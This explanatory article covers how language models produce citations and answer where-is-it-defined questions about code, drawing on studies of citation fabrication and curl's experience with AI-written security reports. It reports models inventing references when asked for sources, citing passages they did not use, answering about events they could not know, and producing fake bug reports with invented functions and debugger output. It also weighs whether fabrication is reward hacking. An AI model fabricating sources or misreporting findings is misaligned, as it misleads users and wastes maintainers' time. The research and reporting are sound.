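# Asking language models to cite sources and locate definitions

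## Where a language model's citations come from

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Users often ask for its sources. They also make location requests, which ask where something is, such as which document contains a claim or which file in a programming project defines a function. The answer to either kind of request contains a citation, which is a pointer from a statement to a source, such as a paper, a web page, a passage, or a file and line range. In both cases, users want grounding, which means tying a statement to evidence outside the model that someone else can inspect.

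Whether a citation grounds a claim depends a good deal on how the model produced it. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, an overview for engineers, describes how a model adds one token, a word or part of a word, and then predicts the next from the lengthened text. It writes references the same way. To gauge how likely a model is to cite, van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, compare the scores of an opening bracket, which starts a reference, and a full stop, which ends the sentence without one. The model then produces the surnames, the year and the digits of a line number, each as a likely continuation of the text so far. It can look up a source only if somebody builds that extra step around it.

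In one hypothetical request, a programmer new to a project asks which function in its code repository (the project's collection of source files) retries failed network requests, and which file defines it. The right answer is `send_with_backoff`, on lines 88 to 121 of `net/transport.py`. In another, someone with migraines who has heard that magnesium supplements make attacks rarer asks for a study that supports the claim.

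### Memory, prompt and tools

The content of a citation can come from what the model retained from training, text already in the prompt, or a tool that searches or reads files. This division follows *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of 134 papers. The survey distinguishes systems that rely on the model's weights from those that bring in outside text, and separates outside text supplied by the user from text fetched by a search.

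Parametric memory is what a model can reproduce from its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, without looking anything up. Models recall some facts much more reliably than others. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified setting that a model trained only to predict text will state falsehoods at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of facts that occur exactly once in its training data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data occur once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get capital cities wrong because these appear so often, but most references are rarer, like birthdays. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that a widely used chatbot, when asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, gave three different titles,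 all wrong.

So a model answering the migraine question from memory may correctly name a well-known trial. It may also give a fabricated citation, one to something that does not exist. These usually look fine. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes author lists that recombine surnames from the right field, and titles that nearly paraphrase those of real papers.

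The model is less likely to answer the programmer's question correctly from memory if the repository is private and wasn't in its training data. It can still answer with `retry_request` in `utils/http.py`, because many projects have a similar function in a similar file. For a popular open-source project, the model might remember the right function name. But its line numbers would come from whatever version was in the training data, and adding or deleting a line near the top of the file shifts every line number below it.

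Putting the source text in the prompt changes the model's task from recall to something closer to copying. If the programmer pastes in the contents of `transport.py`, the model can copy the function's name from it. It can give the file's path only if the path is included, and reliable line numbers only if the paste includes them. If the function is in another file, the prompt doesn't help. The person with migraines might paste five numbered abstracts, and the model could cite number 3. Software can check that pointer against the list or build the pointer itself. Anthropic's *Citations*, which documents a feature of the company's Claude models, describes a system that splits each supplied text document into sentences. The model outputs its citations in a fixed format, and a program turns them into quoted text and positions. Anthropic therefore guarantees that the pointers lead to real places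 in the documents, though a valid pointer can still lead to the wrong sentence.

Pasted text can also contain references to other papers. If one of the five abstracts mentions an earlier trial, the model can copy that mention and cite a paper that was not in the prompt. The citation is then second-hand and only as reliable as the abstract it came from.

A tool is a program that the model can call partway through its work. The model writes a request, and software carries it out and adds the result to the text from which the model continues. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works in large codebases* describes a coding agent that moves through the file system, reads files and searches them with grep, a standard program that lists every line matching a pattern. Anthropic's documentation of the agent's tools also includes a search for files by name. For the programmer, the agent might grep for "retry"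 and find a comment in `net/transport.py`. It then opens the file, finds `send_with_backoff`, and reports the path and the lines it has just read. If the word "retry" doesn't appear near the function, this search misses it, and the agent needs a second search for "backoff" or "attempt" to give a good answer.

For the migraine claim, the tool would search the medical literature and return records of real papers. This removes much of the risk of invented citations, but not all of it, because the model still has to write out the record token by token. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a model connected to a database can corrupt bibliographic data while processing the search results.

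A statement and its citation can come from different places. Some of the systems that Schreieder and colleagues survey write the whole answer first and then search for sources to cite. A sentence about magnesium could then come from what the model learned in training, while its citation comes from a database.

### Retrieval, post-training and abstention

The best-known way of supplying outside text is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG: searching a collection first and giving the model the passages found, so that it answers from them. The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of a hundred words. A retriever turned the question into a list of numbers, compared it with a similar list for every chunk, and picked the few best matches. A second model, the generator,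 then received each of those chunks joined to the question. In one version the probability of an answer is a sum over the retrieved passages:

p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

A passage has more influence on the answer when the retriever scores it higher. Schreieder and colleagues point out that standard RAG does not supply citations by itself, so a designer who wants them has to add them. A model that uses retrieval can also still draw on its parametric memory. Lewis and colleagues noticed that when their system wrote the book title *The Sun Also Rises*, the retrieved passages mattered at the start of the title, and the generator could finish it from its weights.

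A model that has only learned to predict text might continue a question with more questions. Post-training, which follows this first stage, teaches the model to follow instructions and produce preferred answers. According to *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), developers usually train the model first on instructions paired with good responses, then on preferences, for example by rewarding the kind of answer that people rank higher. During post-training, the model learns to answer a request for sources with a list of references in a recognizable format, or a file path with line numbers. People can rank a well-formatted reference highly without looking it up, and Türkoğlu makes the general point that matching human preferences does not establish truthfulness. Developers can also reward other qualities, including whether references are accurate.

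They can also reward abstention, which means saying that no answer or source was found instead of supplying one. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention, counts a reply that declines to answer but then offers a guess as partial abstention. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of abstention, also accepts a reply that points out a problem in the question. This matters for requests to locate something, which tend to presuppose that it is there. If the programmer's project never retries anything, the useful reply is that a search found no such function.

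Wen and colleagues describe several ways to teach a model to abstain, one of which is to replace its wrong or uncertain answers with "I don't know" and train it on the result. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models rewards guessing instead. Suppose a model has one chance in ten of recalling the title of a migraine trial correctly. On a test that counts only right answers, a guess earns 0.1 points on average and an abstention earns nothing. If each wrong answer loses a point, the guess averages 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, and guessing is better than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right is above one half.

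### Four questions about a citation

A citation can fail in several ways, however it was produced. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes citations to documents that do not exist, citations that misrepresent a document, accurate citations of a document that is itself wrong, and citations to a document that played no part in the answer. *LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) scores each citation in a legal report on whether the authority exists, whether the report describes it faithfully, and whether it supports the claim. It then multiplies the three scores, so a zero on any of them gives the citation a total of zero.

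Existence cannot fail alone. If the model invents a magnesium trial, there is no passage to read, so asking whether the passage supports the statement makes no sense. It makes no more sense to ask whether the model relied on it. Only truth remains open, since magnesium may prevent migraines whatever the model made up. The coding case loses even that. When `utils/http.py` does not exist, the programmer has a false answer as well as a bad reference, because the location was the answer. (A merely garbled reference is a milder case: a reader who finds the real paper behind a wrong year can carry on with the other questions.)

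A model can cite a real source that does not support its claim. For example, it might read a trial that measured how long migraine attacks last, misread it, and cite it for the claim that magnesium makes attacks rarer. That claim could still be true on other evidence. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of open biomedical research questions for testing AI agents, uses the label "wrong-paper" for citations whose identifier is real but whose paper does not support the claim. A citation can also give only part of the evidence needed. *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) uses the example of a question about the date of a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document gives Kinshasa as the capital, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. A model that gives the right date but cites only the second document leaves out the evidence that Kinshasa is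 the capital. A programmer has a similar problem when a citation for `send_with_backoff` leads to a line that calls the function, in a file the agent did read, but the definition is somewhere else.

Use differs from the others because a citation can fail on it and still look flawless. van Dort and Heuss imagine a medical system that recalls a fact about drug interactions from training and then attaches a document that happens to confirm it. The document is real and supports the statement, which is true, but the answer would have been the same without it. Such a citation lacks citation faithfulness, which requires the model's statement to have depended on the cited passage. The usual cause is post-rationalization, which Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, describe as answering first and then citing whichever passage looks close enough. A reader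 cannot detect this from the answer, since the text can be identical whether or not the model used the passage.

How much it matters whether a model used the document it cites depends on what the citation is for. Buchmann and Gurevych want models to cite a relevant document even when the fact is already in parametric memory, because the purpose is to let someone verify the response. That suits the programmer, who can open the file and check whether the definition is there. Wallat and colleagues worry about law and medicine, where the documents are hard to follow and a reader may take the citation as a sign of how the model reached its answer. The person with migraines is probably in that position. The two papers also differ over terms. Wallat and colleagues make support a condition of faithfulness, so they count any citation that doesn't support the claim as unfaithful. If support and faithfulness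 are kept separate, the citation to the misread trial above can be faithful but unsupportive, because the model used the trial but got it wrong.

Truth can fail when the other three hold. The magnesium trial exists, it reports fewer attacks, and the model drew its statement from it, but larger trials later find no effect. Checking the citation won't reveal the error, because the source itself is wrong. This error is less likely with code, because the lines that define a function are themselves the answer to where it is defined. But `send_with_backoff` might still contain a working retry loop that nothing in the program calls any more, while a library the project added last year does the retrying.

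## Does asking for a source change the answer?

Many people who ask a model for its sources hope the request will do more than add references at the bottom. They expect it to make the answer itself more reliable. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. A request for a source makes the model look for one.
2. A model that finds no source says so.
3. Therefore, what the model still asserts is grounded.

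This describes a good reference librarian quite well. Whether each step also describes a language model depends on whether the model can search. The person with migraines might send the same request to a chatbot connected to the web or to one that has only its weights, and the two replies can look alike.

### Does the request make the model look?

A model without a search tool cannot look up sources. Adding "cite a study" to the prompt might still improve the answer if it steers the model toward wording it learned from reliable texts.

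Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, tested this idea on the models of the time. They took ordinary questions, appended an instruction such as "Respond by using information from Wikipedia in your response", and gave the models no retrieval. To measure the effect they built the QUIP-Score, short for quoted information precision. It takes every overlapping string of 25 characters in the model's text, about five words each, and checks whether that exact string occurs anywhere in a copy of Wikipedia:

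QUIP-Score = strings in the answer that occur in the corpus / all strings in the answer

Wikipedia's own articles score 99.9%. Random documents from the Pile, a large mixed collection of training text, score about 17%.

On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the best wording of the instruction raised ChatGPT's overlap with Wikipedia from 32.8% to 37.0%. With the US tax code as the corpus, overlap tripled from 4.4% to 13.3%. Weller and colleagues also wrote anti-grounding prompts to check that the instruction's meaning mattered and not just its length. Telling ChatGPT to use information from Reddit lowered the overlap with Wikipedia to 26.5%, though telling it to avoid Wikipedia hardly mattered (32.0%). Smaller models did not improve, and neither did a version of the T5 model without instruction training, but the version with it improved a lot. So the technique depends on the model's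 ability to follow instructions.

ChatGPT had no way to look anything up in this experiment. One of the prompts told it to go to Wikipedia's website and find direct quotes, and it answered anyway. Overlap on Natural Questions went from 32.8% to 32.9%, and the share of correct answers fell from 32.9% to 31.7%.

Answers with more overlap tend to contain fewer errors. When Weller and colleagues checked samples of answers by hand, they found hallucinations in 20% of those with the lowest scores and 6% of those with the highest. But the score is a poor measure of truth. A sentence of 100 characters contains 76 overlapping strings of 25 characters. If a model copies the sentence from Wikipedia and changes one digit in a date, at most 25 of those strings stop matching, so the false sentence still scores at least 67%. The score also doesn't identify an article that a reader could open.

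In some of the paper's results, a prompt increased overlap with Wikipedia without making the answers more accurate. One prompt ended with "Here's a direct quote:", as if the model had already found something on Wikipedia. Overlap on Natural Questions rose by one point, but accuracy fell by more than five. In another example, GPT-J, an open model, had to complete Smokey Bear's slogan about preventing forest fires. It answered "Only you can see me" without the extra instruction; with it, the model answered "Only you can remember" and added a passage about human memory that contained more Wikipedia wording.

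Another problem with treating the quotes as evidence for the answers is that, on the short-answer questions, the models gave the answer before the explanation, and the QUIP-Score covered only the explanation. Any Wikipedia wording in the explanation came too late to inform the answer.

A model with a search tool can at least look for a source, but it's less clear whether asking for one makes it search more thoroughly than it would have anyway.

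The closest published test is an audit of how chatbots handle Canadian journalism. In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) turned on web search in cheaper models from four companies (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast) and asked about 140 recent articles. They used 3,360 prompts, half of which ended with "Please cite your sources." The questions were generic, mentioned details from the article, or named the news outlet.

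The models named the outlet between 1% and 16% of the time when the question was generic and didn't request sources, and between 74% and 97% of the time when the question named the outlet and requested sources. Most of that gap can't be attributed to the request alone, since a model can easily repeat "the Toronto Star" when the question includes it. The share of answers linking to a Canadian news site is more informative. Between the same two conditions, it rose from 45% to 91% for Grok and from 29% to 59% for ChatGPT, but stayed at 69% for Gemini and went from 66% to 64% for Claude.

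Models could search in every condition, and Bridgman and Owen measured whether they named and linked sources, not how many searches they ran. Their results are consistent with a model doing the same search either way and showing more of it when asked for a source. That helps a reader who wants to check the answer, but it doesn't show that the request makes the model look for evidence.

### Does a model with no source say so?

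Measuring the effect of asking for a source requires giving the same model the same questions with and without that request. The audit *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) counts invented references, but counting them can't show what effect the request had.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, ran this comparison on models without search. He registered his hypotheses and analysis plan in May 2026, before collecting any answers. His 900 questions cover US federal case law, academic papers and medicine. In each field, 100 questions call for well-known works, 100 for real but obscure ones, and 100 for works that do not exist. The obscure works had between 2 and 49 citations, few enough that a model probably hadn't memorized them. He searched several databases for each invented work and discarded any that closely resembled a real one.

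The models were twelve checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different stages of training. They came from three series: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Each series had a base model, which had no post-training, and three post-trained versions: one trained on example responses, one trained on preferences as well, and the finished release.

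Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts, which makes 43,200 answers:

- the question alone
- the question plus a request for at least two academic citations in standard format
- the question plus a request for a thorough answer of at least three paragraphs, with no mention of sources
- the question plus an instruction to say so plainly if the model was not certain that a source existed

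Software extracted 40,840 citations and looked them up in five databases of papers and court cases. A language model with web search then judged the unconfirmed ones. An answer counted as fabricating if any of its citations was fake, and an answer with no citations counted as clean.

Asking for citations raised the share of the post-trained models' answers that contained fabrications from 34% to 74%. The request for a long answer was a control for length, since longer answers have more room for references, including fake ones. It raised the share to 45%, so length explains some of the increase but well under half.

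These figures include a correction that Naboulsi made after the models had answered. His registered plan was to accept every citation that the databases matched. He checked 20 of those by hand and found that 8 were fabricated, so he had the judge re-examine 6,852 of the matched citations. Without the correction, asking for citations raised fabrication from 32% to 57%, and asking for a long answer raised it to 45%. The increase is large either way, but its size depends heavily on how the citations are checked. On a sample of 150 citations that Naboulsi labeled himself, the automated check caught 78% of the fabricated ones, and 78% of the citations it marked as fabricated were fabricated.

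Part of the rise occurs because the prompt calls for two citations, and an answer is counted as containing a fake if either one is fake. If every answer had one reference with a 34% chance of being fake, then giving two such references would put at least one fake in 56% of answers, even though each reference would be as reliable as before. That distinction may matter to someone who only wanted one good study, but someone who copies both references into a report is still more likely to include a fake.

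The base models' rate fell instead, from 9% to 1%. Base models barely follow instructions, and when asked for citations they mostly stopped giving them, so most of the drop isn't evidence of honesty. The OLMo base model produced a citation in only 5% of its answers across all four prompts.

Naboulsi then added three checkpoints from his original plan: another post-trained Llama and the base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 72B. The result for post-trained models hardly changed, with fabrication rising from 35% to 75% when they were asked for citations (32% to 59% without the correction). But fabrication also rose in the Qwen base model, from 48% to 72%, and Naboulsi does not know why. The results therefore still support a rise in post-trained models, but not the idea that base models in general become more careful.

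On the larger set he also adjusted for the number of citations in each answer. Before the adjustment, the request changed the odds of fabrication 6.8 times as much in post-trained models as in base models. After it, the factor was 2.3, or 1.5 without the corrected checks. Much of the effect therefore comes from models citing more.

### Why would post-training make this worse?

Naboulsi's title refers to reward hacking, in which a model scores well on its training measure while doing worse at what the measure was supposed to capture. If raters prefer answers with references but don't look them up, they will rate a fake reference as highly as a real one, and training will make the model more likely to produce fakes.

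To see whether such a preference was plausible, Naboulsi trained a simple judge on surface features of an answer's citations: their number, whether the format was right, and whether the authors and venues looked plausible. The judge had no information about which references existed. In paired comparisons, it scored the finished OLMo release's answer above the base model's 86% of the time, but only 52% of the time when both answers had the same number of citations. So the preference came from the number of citations, and convincing-looking author names added almost nothing. A developer who rewarded answers for having more sources would favor the models that fabricate more, though the experiment does not show that any developer did this.

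A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve exploiting a reward, is that the model is following the user's instructions. When the user asks for two citations, it writes two citations. The same ability let ChatGPT use more of Wikipedia's wording on request, but here the model has no means of fulfilling the request because it cannot look anything up.

Both explanations predict that post-trained models will fabricate more when asked for sources, so the main result cannot distinguish between them. The long-answer prompt doesn't help, because it rules out length but not obedience. Naboulsi hoped the obscure works would distinguish between the explanations. A model can hardly recall an obscure paper or a nonexistent one, but only the obscure paper has a correct citation. He predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most steeply for the obscure works, where he thought the temptation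 to fake was greatest, but it didn't. With twelve checkpoints, the experiment had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With fifteen, the chance was 83%, and the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction to his prediction.

The timing also doesn't quite fit reward hacking. Most of the rise in fabrication appeared by the end of training on example responses, when the model imitates text and there is no reward to exploit. Training on preferences added somewhat more, and the last stage added nothing. Imitating answers that always have references would explain this about as well as reward hacking. Deciding between the two explanations would require an experiment that changes only the reward during training. Sahoo and Shenk, in *Better Call Reward*, rewarded a small model for citation count and other surface features, but they studied its yes/no legal answers, not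 whether its references were real.

### What if the model has permission to say no?

The prompts so far, such as the one requiring "at least two academic citations", leave little room for a reply of "none". Naboulsi's remaining prompt, which states that uncertainty is better than a wrong citation, had a large effect. The table gives the share of answers with a fabricated citation. Its levels are lower than those above because it combines base and post-trained models.

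| Work the question calls for | Question alone | Two citations requested | Long answer requested | Permission to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 16% | 45% | 14% | 11% |
| Real but obscure | 29% | 51% | 30% | 8% |
| Nonexistent | 55% | 61% | 68% | 14% |

Permission to abstain cut fabrication on nonexistent works by about three quarters, but it also reduced the number of good references. The share of answers with any citation fell from 68% to 32%. After subtracting the answers with fabricated citations, the share whose citations were all real, or at least not shown to be fake, fell from roughly 34% to 21%. Fabricating answers fell more steeply than the rest. Among answers that cited something, about half included a fake when the model got only the question, compared with about a third when it also had permission to abstain.

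These figures are less clear-cut than they look, partly because the judge became harsher midway through scoring. Naboulsi's main test found no sign that this affected some prompts more than others, but a second test singled out the abstention prompt. The scoring also doesn't distinguish between an answer that admits it has no source and one that omits the source without saying so, though the difference matters to users. Permission helped some checkpoints far more than others.

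Naboulsi's experiment didn't include a prompt with both a request for citations and permission to give none. A careful person would probably include both, and the results don't show which instruction would have more effect on the answer.

A model's output can reflect that it has no source only if something inside the model differs between having one and not having one. Naboulsi looked for such a difference in the finished Tülu 3 model, the post-trained version of the smaller Llama, using probes, which are simple classifiers applied to the numbers a network computes as it processes text. A probe trained to separate true general statements from false ones failed on citations, scoring 0.43 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on citations scored 0.89 on citations from questions it had not seen. A probe based on question difficulty scored only 0.52, so difficulty did not explain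 this result.

So the network's state differs when it writes a fake reference, at least in this one small model, which Naboulsi had compressed to fit on his own graphics card. A developer might be able to use this difference to flag suspicious references. But many things could differ between familiar and unfamiliar strings of names, so the signal isn't good evidence that the model knows the reference is fake and gives it anyway. Naboulsi rules out that conclusion himself.

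### Larger models, and models that search

All of Naboulsi's main results come from open models of 8 to 72 billion parameters without retrieval. He had planned to include closed commercial models but didn't get to them. In an early pilot on Claude Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, asking for citations multiplied the odds of a fabricated one by 2.8. Asking for a long answer multiplied them by 6.3, so length mattered more than the request for citations, unlike in the main results.

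*Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* covers two bigger commercial models, Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o, also without search. All of its prompts ask for references, so it has no comparison with a prompt that doesn't, but it does show what happens when the request gets harder to satisfy. The basic prompt asked for five references, and another version also required them to fall within a range of years, typically the five years up to 2025. With that requirement, the share of references that a checking program could match to real papers fell from 38% to 12% for Claude Sonnet and from 24% to 2% for GPT-4o. Almost all of the references had a year in the permitted range. Both models still supplied five per answer, whereas a model that acknowledged when it had no reference to give would have supplied fewer.

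Asking for more references did not always lower the matched share. When the prompt asked for eight, covering several approaches to a topic, Claude Sonnet's share rose to 48%, while the share for Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters fell from 9% to 2%. A model that has memorized many real papers on a subject can fill a longer list with them, and a smaller model runs out sooner.

How readily models admit ignorance also varies widely between companies. In a separate part of their audit, Bridgman and Owen switched off web search and asked about news events from after each model's training data ended, so no model could have known the answers. GPT-5 mini still gave a substantive reply to 72% of the questions and Grok 4 Fast to 68%, and most of those replies were wrong. For example, a broken main cut off Calgary's water supply, but GPT-5 mini described flash floods. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a substantive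 reply to only 7% of the questions. The larger GPT-5.2 did so for 24%, far less often than GPT-5 mini, so tests of cheap models may overstate how often models answer when they can't know.

Because Haiku was cautious, it showed some knowledge in only 32% of replies about stories from before its cutoff, compared with roughly 90% for the cheap models from the other companies. The prompts did not ask for sources, so the results show the models' default behavior, not how asking for sources would change it.

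When a model can search, "I found nothing" can describe the result of an actual search. Empty results are more common with some tools than others. If the programmer's agent runs grep for a word that isn't in the project, it gets back zero lines. A web search for a study on magnesium and migraine will nearly always return something, relevant or not, so the model has to reject every result before it can report finding nothing suitable. The risk shifts from inventing a paper to citing one that doesn't quite fit. No published experiment appears to have run Naboulsi's comparison on frontier models with search, so it is still unknown how often they cite ill-fitting papers when asked for sources and how often when not asked.

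### Is what remains grounded?

Even if both premises held, the conclusion would also require the model to read its sources correctly and cite them only for what they establish. Asking for a source doesn't obviously help with either.

Naboulsi's experiment does not test it either. He instructed his judge to decide whether each cited work existed and to ignore whether it supported the surrounding claim, and he did not score the answers for accuracy. The jump from 34% to 74% is therefore a finding about references. A model could give the person with migraines the same advice about magnesium without citations or citing two invented trials, which would make the advice no worse but make it look better supported than it was.

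There is little evidence on whether asking for a source changes a model's claims. Weller and colleagues measured accuracy and found that, with their best prompt, ChatGPT's share of correct answers rose by one percentage point on Natural Questions and fell by about one on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. An older OpenAI model improved more, with a relative gain of about a fifth on Natural Questions.

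Supplying a citation has a clearer effect than asking for one. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026), seven models judged claims that sometimes came with a citation. Both real and fabricated citations raised the models' hallucination rates on average. Even a real citation attached to a true claim raised the rate in six of the seven models, by as much as 16 points. Pasting in a half-remembered reference and asking whether it's right may therefore make the answer worse.

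Dropping the demand for citations doesn't solve the problem. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had four systems (Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot) write 36 academic-style documents under looser and stricter citation requirements. Documents written under stricter requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references, while those written under looser ones more often contained claims with no support at all. An average of nine documents per system is too few to conclude much about any one of them. Unsupported claims without references leave readers no source to check, whereas readers can look up an invented reference and fail to find it.

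## Asking where a function is defined

Location requests should work better for code than for almost anything else, because a programmer can search all of a project's files. Failing to find a function there leaves less doubt than failing to find a paper in one database, since another database may have the paper.

Programmers call the name of a function, class or variable a symbol. A symbol's definition is the code that creates it and specifies what it does, and any other use of the name is a reference. In the example project, the definition of `send_with_backoff` begins on line 88 of `net/transport.py` with `def send_with_backoff`, where `def` is the Python keyword that introduces a function. The lines in other files that import or call the function are references.

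The simplest way to find a definition is text search. Grep and the faster ripgrep match characters without parsing the code, so a search for `send_with_backoff` lists the definition among calls, comments and tests. Searching for `def send_with_backoff` returns little besides the definition.

*Finding the change in a large codebase*, a set of UT Austin course slides, advises searching for exact names before concepts. In its example, a PDF didn't update when someone edited the text it was built from. A search for the PDF's exact file name led to the build rule, then to a short script, then to a shared program that the script called, and finally to the text file that the program read. Explaining the fault required only five files.

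An editor's "go to definition" command uses the structure of the code. A program parses every file into functions, classes and statements according to the language's grammar, and records the position of each symbol. When the programmer clicks on a reference, the editor uses the surrounding code and the file's imports to work out which definition the name refers to. If the file contains `from net.transport import send_with_backoff`, the editor goes to `net/transport.py` even when another file has a function with the same name, whereas a text search would list both.

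### A closed collection and a loaded question

A repository is a fixed set of files at any moment, and a text search through a few thousand of them takes seconds. If the search finds nothing, the name almost certainly isn't there, whereas no search of the medical literature can rule out a paper as firmly.

A search for a definition can find nothing even though the function exists. Python code can create a function by assignment, as in `send_with_backoff = with_backoff(send)`, which a search for `def send_with_backoff` would miss. A program can also build a name from pieces while it runs, so the full name appears in no file. The function might belong to an outside library. And ripgrep by default skips files that the project's version control system is set to ignore, which often include generated code. Seeing the exact search command therefore helps in judging whether an empty result means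 the function doesn't exist.

Suppose the programmer first asked a chatbot with no access to the files, and it answered that `retry_request` in `utils/http.py` does the retrying. The programmer then asks an agent that can search the project, "Where is `retry_request` defined?" The question wrongly assumes that the function exists.

The agent searches for the name and finds no matches. A good reply reports this and adds that `send_with_backoff` seems to do the job. But the agent could instead assume it searched badly, try other words, find `send_with_backoff`, and give its location as the answer. The citation would be real, but the programmer would be misled about what the project contains. A model without file access is worse off, because any location it gives has to be a guess.

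A better request is "Is `retry_request` defined anywhere in this repository? Show the search you ran and its output." Here "no" is a complete answer, and the programmer can run the same command to confirm it. Permission to abstain had an effect in Naboulsi's experiment, which gives some reason to expect the wording to matter, though an agent with a search tool might behave differently from his models. The UT Austin slides recommend a similar change to keep the agent from exploring the whole repository. They replace a request to explain how a system works with one for the file and line behind every step, plus a cause that a further test could disprove.

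### Checking the line numbers by program

Because the files are at hand, software can also check a location before anyone reads it. Arafat (2025) built a system for questions about Python code that does this in five steps:

1. Python's own parser cuts every file into functions and classes, and the system stores each piece with its file name and its first and last line.
2. When a question comes in, one search looks for matching words and another for similar meaning. The system combines their scores and selects pieces of code totaling up to about 12,000 characters.
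3. The model receives those pieces and an instruction to cite locations in the form [file:start-end].
4. A program extracts every citation of that form from the answer.
5. It compares each cited range with the pieces that the model received, and flags any citation that overlaps none of them.

Two line ranges in the same file, a–b and c–d, overlap when a ≤ d and c ≤ b. In one of the paper's examples, Code Llama, an open model, had no retrieved code to work from. Asked where a web library constructs a redirect, it cited lines 800–850 of `utils.py`, a file that ends at line 664. No piece of that file could overlap the cited range, so the program would reject the citation whatever pieces the search had found.

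The test is loose, because a citation passes if even one of its lines was in the prompt. If the model had received lines 600–664 and cited lines 650–850, the citation would pass even though most of the cited lines don't exist. It would also pass if the model received two functions and cited the one that doesn't answer the question. But the test requires more than that the code exists, so the program flags a citation to real code that the search didn't retrieve.

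Arafat tested six small open models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on 180 questions about 30 Python repositories and reported 92% citation accuracy. Searching by meaning alone gave 78%, and searching by words alone gave 74%. In all three figures, an answer counts as accurate if it has at least one valid citation, even if its other citations are irrelevant.

They also include citations that the model didn't write. When a model cited nothing in the required form, the system added the location of the top-ranked piece of code, which automatically passes the check because it came from the retrieved set. This fallback supplied the citation in 32% of the answers with a valid one, so the model itself gave a valid location in about 63% of all answers. The exact share is unclear because the paper's figures for individual models are somewhat higher, from 62% to 88%. A fallback citation is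 post-rationalization by design, though Arafat estimates that the top-ranked piece was relevant 87% of the time.

The abstract also claims "zero hallucinations", meaning that none remained after the check. Before the check, the best model hallucinated in 2% of answers and the worst in 19%. Every piece in the prompt came from a real file, so a citation that overlaps one of them must also point to a real file. Arafat inspected a sample of the citations that had passed and found that all the locations existed, which confirmed that the program worked as intended. The inspection couldn't have shown that the explanations were right, and Arafat acknowledges that a model can cite the appropriate code and misinterpret it.

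Still, removing nonexistent locations is worth doing. Arafat put 30 of the questions to a late-2023 version of GPT-4 without retrieval. In 14 of its answers, it cited files that didn't exist or line ranges that were off by 50 to 200 lines.

About 62% of the questions needed code from more than one file, and the system did better on these when it followed imports, as a code editor does. One question was where a web library checks which HTTP methods a page allows. The check is in `routing/map.py`, but the error it raises is defined in `exceptions.py`, which contains few of the question's words and ranked 18th in the search. Following the import from the first file moved it up to third. Following imports raised the share of multi-file questions for which the system cited every file needed from 58% to 82%.

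### The function that curl didn't have

People can take longer than a program to check whether a function exists. In May 2025, the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over networks, received a report of a serious security flaw in its handling of HTTP/3, a web protocol. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) recounts a conference talk in which curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described the report. It included a demonstration of the attack, a description of the test setup, and output from GDB, a debugger that shows what a program is doing while it runs. But the function it listed as the cause did not exist in curl, and the debugger session was fake. Stenberg said he wasted far too much time on the report.

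A text search for the function's name would have shown in seconds that the report was fake. But the name came with a lot of other detail, and a maintainer who receives debugger output will naturally start by asking what went wrong in the debugger. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of slides, analyzes a fake report of this kind, in which even the contents of the processor's registers were invented.

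Such reports became so common that the project stopped paying for confirmed flaws in January 2026. It had been paying between $500 and $10,000 for each one. Stenberg estimated that one in six security reports used to describe a real flaw, and that by early 2026 one in 20 or 30 did.

The reports improved around March 2026, according to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). By October, he writes in *ignore the slop* (2026), invented reports were practically gone. The project had received hundreds of reports in the preceding months, all involving AI to some extent, and he calls them typically accurate but much too long. They often come with a working demonstration, which is much better evidence than a pasted debugger session because the maintainers can run it.

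The remaining errors are mostly about what the code means. In May 2026, an Anthropic model examined curl and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes Stenberg as saying that his team spent hours on them and was left with one vulnerability. Three of the others described behavior that curl's documentation already explains, and the last was an ordinary bug.

A larger batch arrived in November, when an Anthropic scanning service that curl had signed up for reported 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team judged 5 to be vulnerabilities, 36 to be just bugs, 3 not to be bugs at all, and 1 to be completely wrong. That last report had the issue backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described. So 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem, but 36 of those mislabeled a bug as a vulnerability,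 partly because curl had recently raised its bar for what counts as a minor vulnerability.

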